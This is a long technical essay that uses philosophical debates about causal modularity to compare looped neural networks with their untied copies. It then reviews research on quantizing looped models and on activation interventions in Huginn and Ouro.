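The loop meets both. Setting x_2 to 5 replaces the equation x_2 = 0.5·x_1 + 1 and leaves the equations for x_1 and x_3 as they were. By this definition the loop is as modular as the copy, and its three equations can stand for three mechanisms. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on whether "changing" a law means overruling it or rewriting it. Overruling a law fixes its result from outside, while rewriting it makes the result depend on the causes in a new way. The formal definition requires only that someone could overrule each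 law separately.

A shared parameter can be a sign that a model is wrong. Substituting the loop's second equation into its third gives x_3 = w²·x_1 + w + 1. Like the rewritten system in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, this equation holds in every undisturbed run but fails when someone sets x_2. Woodward would reject a model that used it in place of the third equation, because setting x_2 would then disrupt two equations. Cartwright would still count it as a causal law, since x_1 influences x_3 and people often know such laws without knowing the steps in between. The loop's original three equations also share w, but setting x_2 disrupts only one of them.

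Woodward's main argument for modularity is that a model without it leaves something out. Suppose that in a model X causes both Y and Z, with no link between Y and Z. If every way of setting Y also altered how Z depends on X, then Z would change whenever someone set Y, contrary to the model. Setting activations in the loop doesn't cause this problem, but the same argument applies to weights. If we treat the loop's equations as three separate laws that each happen to contain the number 0.5, an engineer who rewrites the second law will also change the third, which the model doesn't predict. Adding a single mechanism node for the weight fixes the problem. This is a reason to include the weights in the graph, and once they are included, the loop and the copy have different graphs.

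### Separate laws, yoked together

Cartwright writes that the carburettor's causal laws are "harnessed together and cannot be changed singly", but she still counts them as several laws, not one.

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, had made a similar argument with a toaster. A sensor expands in the heat and closes a circuit, a solenoid then pulls a catch, and the catch releases a lever. The lever moves the toast rack and breaks the circuit. Because a bolt joins the rack to the lever, no cause affects only the rack. If a system were causal only when each effect had a cause of its own, the toaster would not be a causal system.

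Cartwright distinguishes this requirement, that each effect have its own cause, from the requirement that someone could overrule each law separately. If weights count as causes, the copy meets the first requirement and the loop does not, because each activation in the copy has its own weight, while the loop's three activations share one.

Cartwright thinks the requirement has strange consequences. Whether C causes E would depend on how C comes about and not only on how C and E are related. It would also seem impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse, or to seal a device in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing the rest. Woodward can reply that an intervention need not be physically possible, so we can still ask what would follow from changing one part of the sealed device alone.

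Cartwright and Woodward's deeper disagreement is about what causal equations are for. In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002), Cartwright argues that they are meant to list the causes of each effect and show how the effect depends on them. She treats what would happen if one of the equations ceased to hold as a separate question. Woodward objects that she doesn't independently explain what it means for an equation to be causally correct. On his view, it means that the equation correctly predicts what would happen under interventions.

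Cartwright's reply to Woodward uses the example of a car. Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster, which is a genuine causal relation, but it holds only because of how the car is built. She calls the arrangement of parts that makes such a relation hold a "nomological machine". In a loop, the nomological machine would be the weight store and the circuits that read from it, and the causal laws would be the three update equations. On Cartwright's reading, the loop and the untied copy have the same causal laws for their activations, but different nomological machines make those laws true.

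Cartwright's case for counting several laws is weaker for the loop than for the carburettor. The carburettor's laws describe different activities. Pistons suck in air, low-pressure air draws out fuel and a valve lets air through, and Cartwright believes that specific verbs like these carry information that the word "cause" leaves out. Every iteration of the loop multiplies by 0.5 and adds 1, which looks more like one law with three instances. Woodward argues that anyone who counts several mechanisms where none can change separately needs some other way to tell them apart. Happening at different times isn't enough to make the iterations separate mechanisms, because a hammer that drives three nails would then contain three mechanisms.

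Cartwright's wider claim is that there are many kinds of causal relation and no single detailed feature that they all share. She examines theories based on probabilities, modularity, physical processes and other ideas, and finds that each works for the examples its supporters favour but fails for those favoured by supporters of rival theories. She would still keep modularity, because questions about separate changes have clear answers in systems that have it. If she is right, we can't settle whether a loop and its copy have the same causal structure until we know what we want the answer for.

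Woodward accepts that causal relations vary a great deal but thinks that causal claims have a common meaning, which concerns the results of interventions. He is less firm about modularity. He suggests that it may be a default assumption that is usually reliable but sometimes wrong, like the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. If so, a system could violate modularity without refuting the interventionist account.

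### Replies about variables, replies about parameters

In a review of one of Cartwright's books, Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers the carburettor example directly. Cartwright assumes that to replace an equation you have to change its parameters. Pearl shows why you don't with two falling objects, whose accelerations are

a_1 = g
a_2 = g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Nobody can change g for one object only. But if you catch the first object, its equation becomes a_1 = 0, while the second stays the same. Your hand adds a force that cancels gravity, and g keeps its value. In the carburettor, an engineer could similarly install a flow regulator at the emulsion tube, which would fix the flow of fuel without altering the chamber.

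The falling objects resemble the loop even more closely than the carburettor does, because the same number appears in both equations. Catching one object corresponds to setting x_2, and g corresponds to w. Pearl's reply works for activations, but he concedes the point about parameters when he says that nobody can modify g in only one equation. His reply therefore doesn't cover interventions on parameters, which are the ones on which the loop and the copy differ.

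Pearl also argues that replacing an equation is an operation on the model and doesn't require the technology to carry it out. No law or educational campaign can stop people from smoking, but scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and work it out from experiments that are possible. This part of the reply does extend to parameters. We can write 0.6 in the loop's second equation, leave 0.5 in the others, and calculate the result, but the new equations describe a partly untied network. The calculation shows what a separate w_2 would do if the loop had one, but it is no evidence that the loop has one.

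Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, answer Cartwright mainly by rebuilding their argument for the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can give us further information about it. They say that some of her criticisms about causation and manipulation do not persuade them, but they do not address the carburettor. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replies that their proof is invalid. She adds that its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

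The Markov condition is about variables, so it doesn't apply to a weight that never varies. It matters when we compare many loops with different weights. Suppose a factory makes three-step loops with various weights and starting values, and we pick out those in which x_2 is 2.5. One has x_1 = 3, so its weight is 0.5 and its output is 2.25. Another has x_1 = 2, so its weight is 0.75 and its output is 2.875. Knowing x_1 therefore helps us predict x_3 even when we already know x_2, which violates the Markov condition if the graph is just the chain x_0 → x_1 → x_2 → x_3. Adding W as a direct cause of each activation removes the violation.

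Networks whose three weights were chosen independently would not show this pattern, but untied copies of the factory's loops would, because each copy got all its weights from a single loop. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, connect the causal Markov condition to the expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Here we can infer from the correlation that the three weights have a common source, but someone has to edit one of them to find out whether they still share a store.

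### Fat-handed changes

A manipulation is fat-handed if it changes the variable the experimenter means to change and also affects the outcome by some other route. Woodward's example is an experiment by the neurobiologist Karl Lashley, who wanted to know whether the visual cortex helps rats blind from birth to run mazes. Lashley could not destroy most of the visual cortex without damaging nearby areas, so he varied the extra damage. In one group of rats he also damaged the hippocampus but spared the auditory cortex, and in another he did the reverse. All the groups got worse at the maze, which made it unlikely that the extra damage explained the whole decline.

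Whether a weight change is fat-handed depends on what the experimenter is testing. Raising the loop's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 is a proper intervention for testing how the weight affects the output. It is fat-handed as a test of what iteration 2 contributes, because the new weight also acts at iterations 1 and 3. The output rises by 0.574, whereas raising w_2 alone in the copy adds 0.15. Attributing the whole rise to iteration 2 would overestimate its contribution almost fourfold.

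Lashley's method won't work with weight changes alone, since every edit to the loop's weight affects the same three iterations. But an experimenter can combine a weight change with activation interventions:

1. Raise w to 0.6, hold x_1 at 3 and record x_2, which is 2.8.
2. Restore w to 0.5, run the loop again and set x_2 to 2.8. The output is 2.4.

The rise is 0.15, as in the copy. Pearl defends this kind of indirect inference, and it also works for larger, nonlinear loops if the experimenter transfers everything that the next iteration uses. Changing the weight at iteration 2 alone therefore has a definite effect, which we can measure on the loop even though no single edit to the stored weight produces it.

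Cartwright suggests another approach, which she illustrates with drug trials. Taking a medicine can help patients both through the drug and through their belief that they are receiving treatment. Researchers usually give a control group a dummy treatment and subtract that group's improvement from the treated group's, instead of looking for a way to give the drug that avoids the effect of belief. Cartwright argues that, in general, an experimenter needs to know how much of the effect comes by other routes, but that amount need not be zero.

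Raising w_1 and w_3 in the copy adds 0.37 to the output. Subtracting that from the loop's 0.574 leaves 0.204 for iteration 2, not 0.15. Cartwright's method assumes that the iterations' contributions add up, but in the loop they interact.

### How much rebuilding is allowed

Woodward can simply reply that the rack can be moved separately once it is unbolted from the lever, even if the result is no longer a toaster of that design. For Cartwright, the change of design matters, because the bolt is part of what makes this the system whose laws we are studying.

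The same disagreement arises for the loop. An engineer could attach a device that adds 0.1·x_1 to x_2, which would make the second equation

x_2 = 0.5·x_1 + 1 + 0.1·x_1 = 0.6·x_1 + 1

for every input, while w stayed at 0.5. The device works like the hand in Pearl's example, which adds a force and leaves gravity alone. If attaching it counts as an intervention on the loop, then the loop's second law can change while the others stay the same, and the loop has three mechanisms, just like the copy. Woodward's answer to the toaster thus threatens the count of one mechanism that his own criterion seemed to support.

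We can defend that count because unbolting the rack separates parts the toaster already has, whereas the device adds a new stored number, 0.1, which applies only at iteration 2. Woodward proposes a restriction on adding variables, though for a different problem. The British government could decide to tax bread according to the sea level in Venice, but this would create a new causal structure and would not show that sea levels already affected bread prices. Similarly, attaching the device creates a separate parameter for iteration 2. If we accept this restriction, the loop has one law that an engineer can rewrite and the copy has three, so their causal structures differ. If we allow any added device, we can change every law in either network separately, and counting mechanisms this way no longer distinguishes them.

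## Fixed and fresh errors in compressed looped models

Engineers often overwrite the weights of a finished model so that it needs less memory and runs faster. A weight usually takes up 16 or 32 bits, and quantization rounds it to one of the few values that 8, 4 or even 2 bits can represent. On a 3-bit grid of multiples of 0.3, for example, 0.5 becomes 0.6. Rounding is particularly useful for looped models because the processor has to read the same weights from memory on every iteration, and weights with fewer bits take less time to read.

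Rounding a loop's weights is a parameter intervention that changes every iteration in the same way. Rounding would not by itself distinguish a loop from its untied copy, because the simplest method moves each weight to the nearest allowed value, so equal weights stay equal. Some compression research is still relevant to the difference between the two networks, because it compares errors that stay the same on every iteration with errors that vary.

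### Changes that last and changes that fade

The loop x → 0.5x + 1 from the three-step example approaches 2 if it keeps running, because each iteration halves its distance from 2. A loop settles when its steps keep shrinking like this, and the value it approaches is its settled state.

Suppose the value has reached 2 when an engineer's changes to the weights take effect. The next six values depend on which layers the changes affect:

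| Iteration after the change | Every weight at 0.6 | First weight at 0.6, the rest at 0.5 | Weights alternating between 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2.1 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.392 | 2.05 | 2.128 |
| 4 | 2.435 | 2.025 | 1.851 |
| 5 | 2.461 | 2.0125 | 2.111 |
| 6 | 2.477 | 2.00625 | 1.844 |

With a weight of 0.6 throughout, the loop settles at 2.5. The same change in one layer of a long untied stack adds 0.2, which halves at each later layer and falls to 0.00625 after five. When the weights alternate, the value ends up swinging between about 1.84 and 2.11 instead of settling at 2.

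If every layer's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the value ends up between about 1.67 and 2.5, and it approaches 2.5 only when all the weights are 0.6. So among changes of up to 0.1 per layer, the tied change moves the settled state the furthest, while changes that vary between layers partly cancel. An untied copy moves just as far if its weights all change together.

Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, define the push, δ, as the error that one altered iteration makes at the old settled state, and the settling shift as how far the settled state moves as a result. Suppose each altered iteration multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is less than 1. Starting from the old settled state, the first altered iteration moves the state by δ, the second by at most Lδ, the third by at most L²δ, and so on. These moves add up to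 at most δ/(1 − L), so the settling shift can't exceed that amount. In the example, δ is 0.2 and L is 0.6, so the limit is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, exactly the distance from 2 to 2.5. Using the original loop's rate of 0.5 would give 0.4, which is too small. Kolawole and colleagues divide both the push and the shift by the size of the settled state, which doesn't affect the argument.

*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) proves how much the weights in one class of network can change with the network still guaranteed to settle. The limit is a margin m, computed from the weights. If the change is smaller than m, the altered network still has a single settled state, and its distance from the old one is at most the change divided by m, times the size of the new state. For the one-weight loop, m is 1 − w, or 0.5, so raising w by 0.1 gives a limit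 of 0.1/0.5 × 2.5 = 0.5 again. Raising w by 0.5 produces x → x + 1, which never settles. In a network that Li and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, the margin was 0.227. The network diverged when its weights were rounded to 3 or 4 bits and converged at 5 bits or more.

They give a separate bound for errors that vary from step to step. Such errors leave the state within some distance of the settled state, and it converges fully if the errors shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The alternating column shows the ordinary case, in which the errors continue and the value keeps moving. More iterations don't fully remove the error in that case, but the network's answer may still be right if small movements around the settled state don't change it.

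### Noise added once and noise drawn at every call

Kolawole and colleagues looked for settled states in 33 models from five families:

- 24 small puzzle solvers, which work on Sudoku and mazes
- one convolutional network that solves mazes
- three implicit models, which use a numerical solver to find the settled state
- four looped language models: Huginn, Recurrent-OLMo-2 and two sizes of Ouro
- one diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step

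Most of the puzzle solvers are versions of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters. In its usual Sudoku configuration, it applies a two-layer block 21 times in each "supervision step" and runs 16 steps, for a total of 336 applications. To combine information from different squares, some versions use an MLP mixer, whose mixing weights are the same for every puzzle, while others use an attention mixer, which computes its mixing weights from each input. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is similar but loops two separate modules.

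If rounding errors built up without limit, a rounded model should fall further behind its unrounded version the longer both run. Kolawole and colleagues tested 22 combinations of puzzle solver and rounding format that kept at least half the original accuracy. The gap widened in one of the 22 when they added supervision steps, and in none when they added outer cycles, the larger repetitions within a step. It widened in three when they added inner cycles, the fastest repetitions, but they make no claim about those.

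They then asked whether it matters that a rounding error is the same on every iteration. In three Sudoku models, they replaced rounding with two kinds of random noise. For a fixed error, they added noise to the weights once and kept it for the whole run. For a fresh error, they added new noise to the input of every linear layer at every call. They chose noise levels at which the two kinds distorted the final state by similar amounts, and extended the runs from 16 supervision steps to 512. They made five random draws for each model at each of three noise levels. The table counts the draws in which the longer run closed at least part of the accuracy gap.

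| Model | Fresh error, two lower levels | Fresh error, highest level | Fixed error, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with MLP mixer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |
| TRM with attention mixer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 15 |
| HRM | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

More loops repaired some of the damage in all 30 draws at the two lower levels of fresh noise, and all of it in 11 of them. In HRM, the gap at the lowest level shrank from 17.2 percentage points to 1.4 with fresh noise, but grew from 7.2 points to 9.3 with a fixed error. The gap widened in 12 of HRM's 15 fixed-error draws and in 5 of the MLP mixer's 15, so when more loops don't repair an error, the gap can still grow slightly as the run continues. The state was not necessarily drifting, because the unrounded model may have become more accurate in the meantime.

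The size of the error also matters. When Kolawole and colleagues increased fresh noise in the MLP-mixer model from 0.2 to the highest level, 0.5 of the normal spread of the inputs, accuracy at the default depth fell from 62.9% to 2.3%. This noise averages to zero and has no preferred direction, so a large enough error can ruin a model without accumulating.

The attention mixer is an unexplained exception. Kolawole and colleagues suspected that its attention might narrow to a single square as the state settled, which would make the error vanish. They wrote down in advance what they would see if this were true, but the measurements did not show it. Real rounding followed the same pattern as fixed noise. No rounded MLP-mixer or HRM model caught up with its original over 512 steps, but three attention models with 3-bit weights did so completely.

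### Restoring the weights before the end of a run

Kolawole and colleagues count a model as collapsed when rounding makes it lose more than half its accuracy. If a collapsed model's loop still settles, but on the wrong state, a few iterations with more precise weights should restore its accuracy. In 88% of the collapsed models, the last steps were still shrinking. The median collapsed model kept 5% of its original accuracy but recovered to 96% after 16 more iterations with the original weights. With weights rounded to 8 bits for those 16 iterations, it recovered to 95%.

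HRM with 2-bit weights solved 14% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 48% for the unrounded model. Each of its late steps was about 0.93 times as long as the one before. At that rate, the bound δ/(1 − L) allows a small error repeated in every iteration to move the settled state by up to about 14 times the error's size. Recovery is also slow, with about 31% of a displacement left after 16 iterations. Even so, running 16 final iterations with 8-bit weights raised the score to 45%, which recovered most of the loss.

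Huginn recovered in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, it answered 42% correctly with its original weights and 3% with 3-bit weights. When Kolawole and colleagues used 3-bit weights for the first 16 of its 32 iterations and the original weights for the rest, it answered 40% correctly. Recurrent-OLMo-2 fell from 41% to 2% and recovered to 45%. They used only 100 questions, so each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but the drops and recoveries are much larger than that.

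Switching weights halfway through a run turns a loop into a partly untied network. An untied copy of Huginn with 3-bit weights in its first 16 blocks and the original weights in its last 16 would do the same calculation. The copy would therefore also score 42% with no blocks rounded, 3% with all of them rounded and 40% with only the first half rounded. A loop that keeps one set of weights for the whole run can get only the first two scores. Here, the two networks' different intervention profiles for weights correspond to a large difference in what a working language model can do.

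### Loops that do not settle

A loop such as x → x + 1 never settles, and changes to x do not fade, so small errors accumulate. If one layer of its untied copy adds an extra 0.2, every later value is 0.2 too high. If each of 100 layers adds an extra 0.2, the result is 20 too high.

Deterministic diffusion sampling behaves somewhat like this. A diffusion model starts from random noise and applies the same denoising network repeatedly, but the noise level changes at each step, so the process isn't converging to a fixed point of one repeated operation. Kolawole and colleagues rounded the denoiser's weights to 4 bits and compared its images with the original model's using FID, a standard distance between sets of images. With the deterministic sampler DDIM, the distance rose from about 40 after 10 steps to 304 after 100.

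The older sampler DDPM uses the same denoiser but adds new random noise at every step. With the same 4-bit weights, its distance was 24.3 after 50 steps and 22.3 after 1,000. With coarser rounding, its distance also grew with the number of steps. Whether a fixed weight error builds up therefore depends on its size and on how the rest of the process affects earlier errors, not only on the reuse of the weights.

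Ouro, the other boundary case, gets worse beyond its usual four loops even with its original weights. In one test the larger version scored 69.0% with four loops, 66.8% with five and 64.0% with six. Since Ouro doesn't settle, the theory gives no reason to expect later loops to undo an earlier error. Still, restoring the original weights for the final loops sometimes helped compressed versions. With 4-bit weights the smaller Ouro scored 7%, and restoring the original weights for its last two loops raised this to 66%, against 73% for the uncompressed model. With 3-bit weights it scored 0% with or without this change.

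### What accumulates?

Many engineers explain the failure of compressed loops differently: each iteration adds a rounding error and passes the total on to the next, so the damage accumulates. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LoopQ*, gave a mathematical version of this account in May 2026. If e_t is the error in the state before loop t, q_t the new error that the rounded loop makes, and γ_t the most that the unrounded loop can stretch an existing error, then

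e_(t+1) ≤ q_t + γ_t · e_t.

This inequality is compatible with both accounts. If γ_t stays at some value γ below 1 and each new error is at most q, the total cannot exceed q/(1 − γ), which has the same form as the limit on the settling shift. The inequality allows unlimited growth only when γ_t is 1 or more. The disagreement is therefore about whether real loops shrink existing errors.

Fang and colleagues found that the error in a rounded Ouro grew across its four loops. That fits the accumulation account, but Kolawole and colleagues found that Ouro does not settle. Four loops would be too few to decide the matter in any case, because a bounded error can also grow at first. In the first column of the table above, the displacement grows from 0.2 to 0.435 over the first four iterations, although it can never pass 0.5.

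In *LoopQuant*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), who also favour the accumulation account, divide each loop's new error into the part it would make on the correct state and the part due to drift inherited from earlier loops. Both parts are present even in a loop that has settled. At 2.5, a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 adds an error of 0.25 per iteration, of which 0.2 would arise at the correct value of 2 and 0.05 comes from the displacement of 0.5. The original weight would halve that displacement to 0.25, and the added error brings it back to 0.5. The total error therefore stays constant, although every iteration inherits some error and adds more.

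Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) offer a closer rival to the settling account in *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*. They rounded both the weights and the activations of a TRM to 4 bits. With a single scale for each tensor (an array of numbers), Sudoku accuracy fell from 84.1% to 0.0%. They attribute the collapse to a bias, an error that pushes the state in nearly the same direction every time the model reuses the block. The direction was indeed almost constant from step to step. But they derive the same kind of limit as Kolawole and colleagues, so the displacement should stop growing if the rounded loop still contracts distances.

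The two groups disagree more sharply about whether the error has to be biased. Noise that averages to zero across the network can still push in the same direction on every iteration if the same draw is reused. Kolawole and colleagues found that, in HRM, fixed noise with a zero average did as much harm as fixed noise with a consistent sign. This suggests that repetition does the damage, whether or not the noise averages to zero. However, Ingolfsson and colleagues also found that adding inner cycles raised the share of squares the original model filled correctly from 81% to 94%, but lowered it from 35% to 25% in the rounded model. Kolawole and colleagues have no general answer to this, because their claim that the gap doesn't widen doesn't cover inner cycles.

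Ingolfsson and colleagues trained a TRM with separate weights for its inner positions, which cut the number of times each weight was used from 336 to 48. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits reduced the tied model's accuracy from 84.1% to 78.5% and the less tied model's from 69.8% to 68.9%. This is consistent with the idea that reusing weights makes errors worse, but the less tied model was trained separately and was not an untied copy of the tied model.

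Fang and colleagues came closer by unrolling a trained Ouro into four loops and quantizing each separately. Average accuracy on five tasks was 61.43%, compared with 23.63% for a shared quantized version and 64.07% for the original. However, they tuned each loop's quantization to the activations it received, so the gain could come from a better fit rather than from independent errors cancelling. The separate copies also used 2.83 gibibytes, slightly more than the 2.67 used by the unquantized loop.

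### One component or every component

Two changes that affect every iteration can have very different effects depending on where they occur. In *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, Li (2026) separately rounded the weights of Huginn's adapter, which combines the current state with the original prompt at the start of each iteration, and its core, which then processes the result. At each position in 50 maths prompts, Li checked whether the rounded and unrounded models had the same most likely next word. They agreed 87.9% of the time with 4-bit weights in the core alone, but 10.5% of the time with 4-bit weights in the adapter alone, almost the same as when Li rounded both.

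Li explains the difference by how the state travels through the loop. Each block of the core adds its result to its input, so the incoming state also passes through directly. The adapter has no such direct path, so an error there affects everything that enters the next iteration. The kind of error also matters. Randomly changing the adapter's weights did much less harm than rounding them, but still more than randomly changing the core's weights.

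To measure the effect of feedback, Li ran the rounded adapter again but gave it, at every iteration, the state that the unrounded model would have had. This kept earlier errors from reaching the adapter, and agreement rose from 10.4% to 69.2%. Li combined a weight change with activation interventions, as in the method described earlier. Because the state enters each iteration only through the adapter, an untied copy of Huginn would also show 69.2% agreement if only its last block had a rounded adapter, and 10.4% if all 32 blocks did. Rounding the last block's adapter is a severe test, since no later blocks remain in which the error could fade.

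The formula δ/(1 − L) strictly applies only where distances shrink in every direction, and Li found that this isn't always true of Huginn. Near the states that Huginn reached after 32 iterations, small differences grew in at least one direction on 9 of 30 prompts with the original weights, and on all 30 after Li rounded the adapter. Kolawole and colleagues likewise found Sudoku models that settle even though they stretch some differences. For such models, the formula illustrates how a fixed error can have a limited effect, but it doesn't guarantee one.

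The studies' results also differ for Huginn with 4-bit weights and one scale per output channel. In Li's test, rounding the adapter and core this way cut the model's GSM8K score from 34% to 0%, whereas Kolawole and colleagues report a fall from 42% to 33%. The difference would make sense if Kolawole and colleagues had rounded the core but not the adapter.

### Giving each layer its own error

Fresh noise resembles independent changes to the layers of an untied copy, because each application of the block gets a different error. But Kolawole and colleagues acknowledge that they put fresh noise in the layers' inputs and fixed noise in the weights, and these have different effects even in the one-weight loop. Noise e in the input gives 0.5(x + e) + 1, which shifts the result by 0.5e for every x and still halves distances. Changing the weight to 0.6 shifts the result by 0.1x and makes distances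 shrink more slowly. In a Sudoku model, a single weight change also affects many squares in related ways, whereas the input noise is different for every number in a layer's input.

Kolawole and colleagues ran one comparison with both kinds of noise in the same place. They added noise to the inputs of the MLP-mixer model and either redrew it at every call or kept the first draw. At a noise level of 0.2, accuracy was 62.9% with fresh noise and 43.8% with fixed noise, so repeating the same error is harmful in itself. But these runs used the default 16 supervision steps, so they do not show whether more steps would repair one kind of error and not the other.

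None of these studies gives every layer of an untied copy its own independent weight error. An experiment that did so could unroll the MLP-mixer TRM into 336 separately stored blocks and compare three kinds of change:

1. Add one draw of weight noise to every block, which reproduces a fixed error in the loop.
2. Add a new draw of the same size to each block.
3. Add a single draw to one block, and repeat this for blocks at different depths.

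The experimenters would then lengthen the stack and see whether the accuracy gap closes. They would not need to store hundreds of copies, since a program could add the right noise to the weights just before each application of the block and remove it afterwards. If the settling account is right, the gap should remain in the first case, shrink in the second if the noise is small enough, and shrink in the third as more blocks follow the altered one. If the gap also remained in the second case, the repairs that Kolawole and colleagues observed would have occurred because they put the fresh noise in the inputs, not because it changed from call to call.

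## Changing the activations of single iterations in Huginn and Ouro

An activation intervention can change a single iteration of a loop, whereas rounding changes all of them. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran eleven kinds of experiment on Huginn, Ouro and a conventional language model to find out whether looped models have a "global workspace", the central idea of one theory of consciousness. Their results also show how a working loop responds to changes in single iterations.

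### Two loops and a conventional model

| Model | Parameters | Stored layers | Layer applications per run | Where training scored the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | 192 | after every loop |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 | 68 | after the last layer |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 64 | 64 | after the last layer |

Huginn has a two-layer "prelude" that turns the text into vectors, a four-layer core that loops, and a two-layer "coda" that turns the final state into a prediction. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times, for a total of 2 + 64 + 2 = 68 layer applications. Only the core is tied, so an untied copy would need 16 cores but still one prelude and one coda. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of iterations, about 32 on average, and adjusted the core's weights using only the last eight iterations.

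Ouro loops its whole stack. Because Zhu and colleagues scored its predictions after every loop, the state at the end of a loop has to work as both a prediction and the input to the next loop. They started with 24 layers, then duplicated them to make 48 and continued training. Each layer and its duplicate began with equal weights but were stored separately, so training could make them differ.

Qwen3.6-27B gives every layer its own weights, and it differs from the looped models in other ways too. For example, three of every four layers use a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet to move information between positions in the text, whereas most language models use attention.

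### Each pass as its own node

Wang and Reid treat every application of a stored layer as a separate node, which they call a virtual layer. Layer 10 of Ouro's stack becomes virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154, one for each loop. Standard recording software attaches to the stored layer, so each loop overwrites the previous loop's reading. Their adapter stores the four readings separately and lets an experimenter change the activation at any single virtual layer.

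*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses a similar scheme for activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another run. Each patch specifies the pass, the position in the text and the place within the block. The replacement can also come from a different pass of the same run.

Wang and Reid's main instrument is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced for conventional models. A Jacobian records how much each number in a later activation changes when an experimenter nudges each number in an earlier one. In the three-step loop x → 0.5x + 1, raising x_1 by 0.1 raises x_3 by 0.025, so the sensitivity of x_3 to x_1 is 0.25. In Ouro, the activation at each position in the text has 2,048 numbers, so the Jacobian is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns.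 The lens averages these tables over many prompts:

J_v = average of ∂h_target / ∂h_v

where h_v is the activation at virtual layer v and h_target is the activation at a chosen later layer. Wang and Reid used 1,000 prompts.

Multiplying an activation by J_v and applying the model's output layer gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model output. For example, Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In loop 1 the lens showed words for footwear, and from loop 2 it showed "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt. The lens also gives each word a direction in activation space, which an experimenter can add, remove or swap for another.

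A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed mostly punctuation during the first three loops. Wang and Reid therefore fitted separate lenses, aimed at the end of each loop for Ouro and at several points during the run for Huginn.

### A deeper network or one programme run repeatedly?

Wang and Reid used the lens to test two readings of a looped model. If the model is a deeper network that happens to reuse its weights, only a layer's position in the run should matter. If it runs one programme repeatedly, the Jacobians should repeat from one iteration to the next. Both predictions held, but for Jacobians with different targets.

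The Jacobians from Ouro's virtual layers to its final output showed no sign of weight-tying. Wang and Reid compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two Jacobians with the same pattern and near 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity fell smoothly with distance, from 0.989 for neighbouring virtual layers to 0.804 for layers 48 apart and 0.087 for layers 190 apart. It did not rise at multiples of 48, where Ouro reuses the same stored layer.

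Jacobians from applications of the same stored layer had an average similarity of 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs. Distance alone could explain this gap, because applications of the same layer are 48, 96 or 144 steps apart, with an average of 80, while the average for all pairs is about 64. The lower figure therefore does not show that sharing weights makes Jacobians less alike. The absence of a rise at multiples of 48 steps is better evidence of how sharing weights affects similarity.

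When Wang and Reid instead measured each layer's effect on the end of its own loop, the Jacobians repeated across loops. Matching layers in different Ouro loops had an average similarity of 0.885, against 0.716 for layers at different distances from the end of their loops. On Huginn, the lenses aimed at iterations 8 and 12 had an agreement of 0.9991, although Wang and Reid had fitted them separately. Misaligning the lenses by one iteration reduced their agreement to 0.43.

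The three-step loop shows how both readings can be right. The sensitivity of x_3 is 0.125 to x_0, 0.25 to x_1 and 0.5 to x_2, so an activation's effect on the output depends on how many steps remain. But each value's sensitivity to the previous one is always 0.5.

In a real model, equal weights don't guarantee equal Jacobians, because the layers are nonlinear, so their sensitivity depends on the activations they receive. This is why Ouro's loops match only approximately. Loops 3 and 4 match best, at 0.988. After loop 3, the model's prediction already agrees with its final one for 92% of tokens (words or parts of words).

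### Changing one loop or all of them

In one experiment, Wang and Reid used prompts whose answers depend on an unstated concept, such as a country. They swapped that concept's direction for another's and checked whether the answer changed to match the new concept. In a second, they removed the concept's direction and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. In a third, they removed the ten lens directions that best described each activation.

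On Ouro they intervened in loops 2 to 4, and on Huginn in three windows leading up to iterations 8, 12 and 16.

| Where they intervened | Answers switched by an exchange | Answers kept, one direction removed | Answers kept, ten directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 73 of 192 (38%) | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 40 of 192 (21%) | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 48 of 192 (25%) | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
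| Huginn, all three windows | 25 of 192 (13%) | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 25 of 192 (13%) | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 5 of 192 (3%) | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |

Ouro's answers switched most often when Wang and Reid maintained the exchange through every remaining loop. Changing only loop 3 switched 29% of answers. Single-loop changes failed for different reasons in different loops. After a failed exchange in loop 2, the new answer typically reached rank 7 among the model's candidate words but fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place because later loops had recomputed it from the prompt. No later loop can undo a change in loop 4, but by then the original answer was already in first place, and the exchange typically raised the new one only to rank 11.

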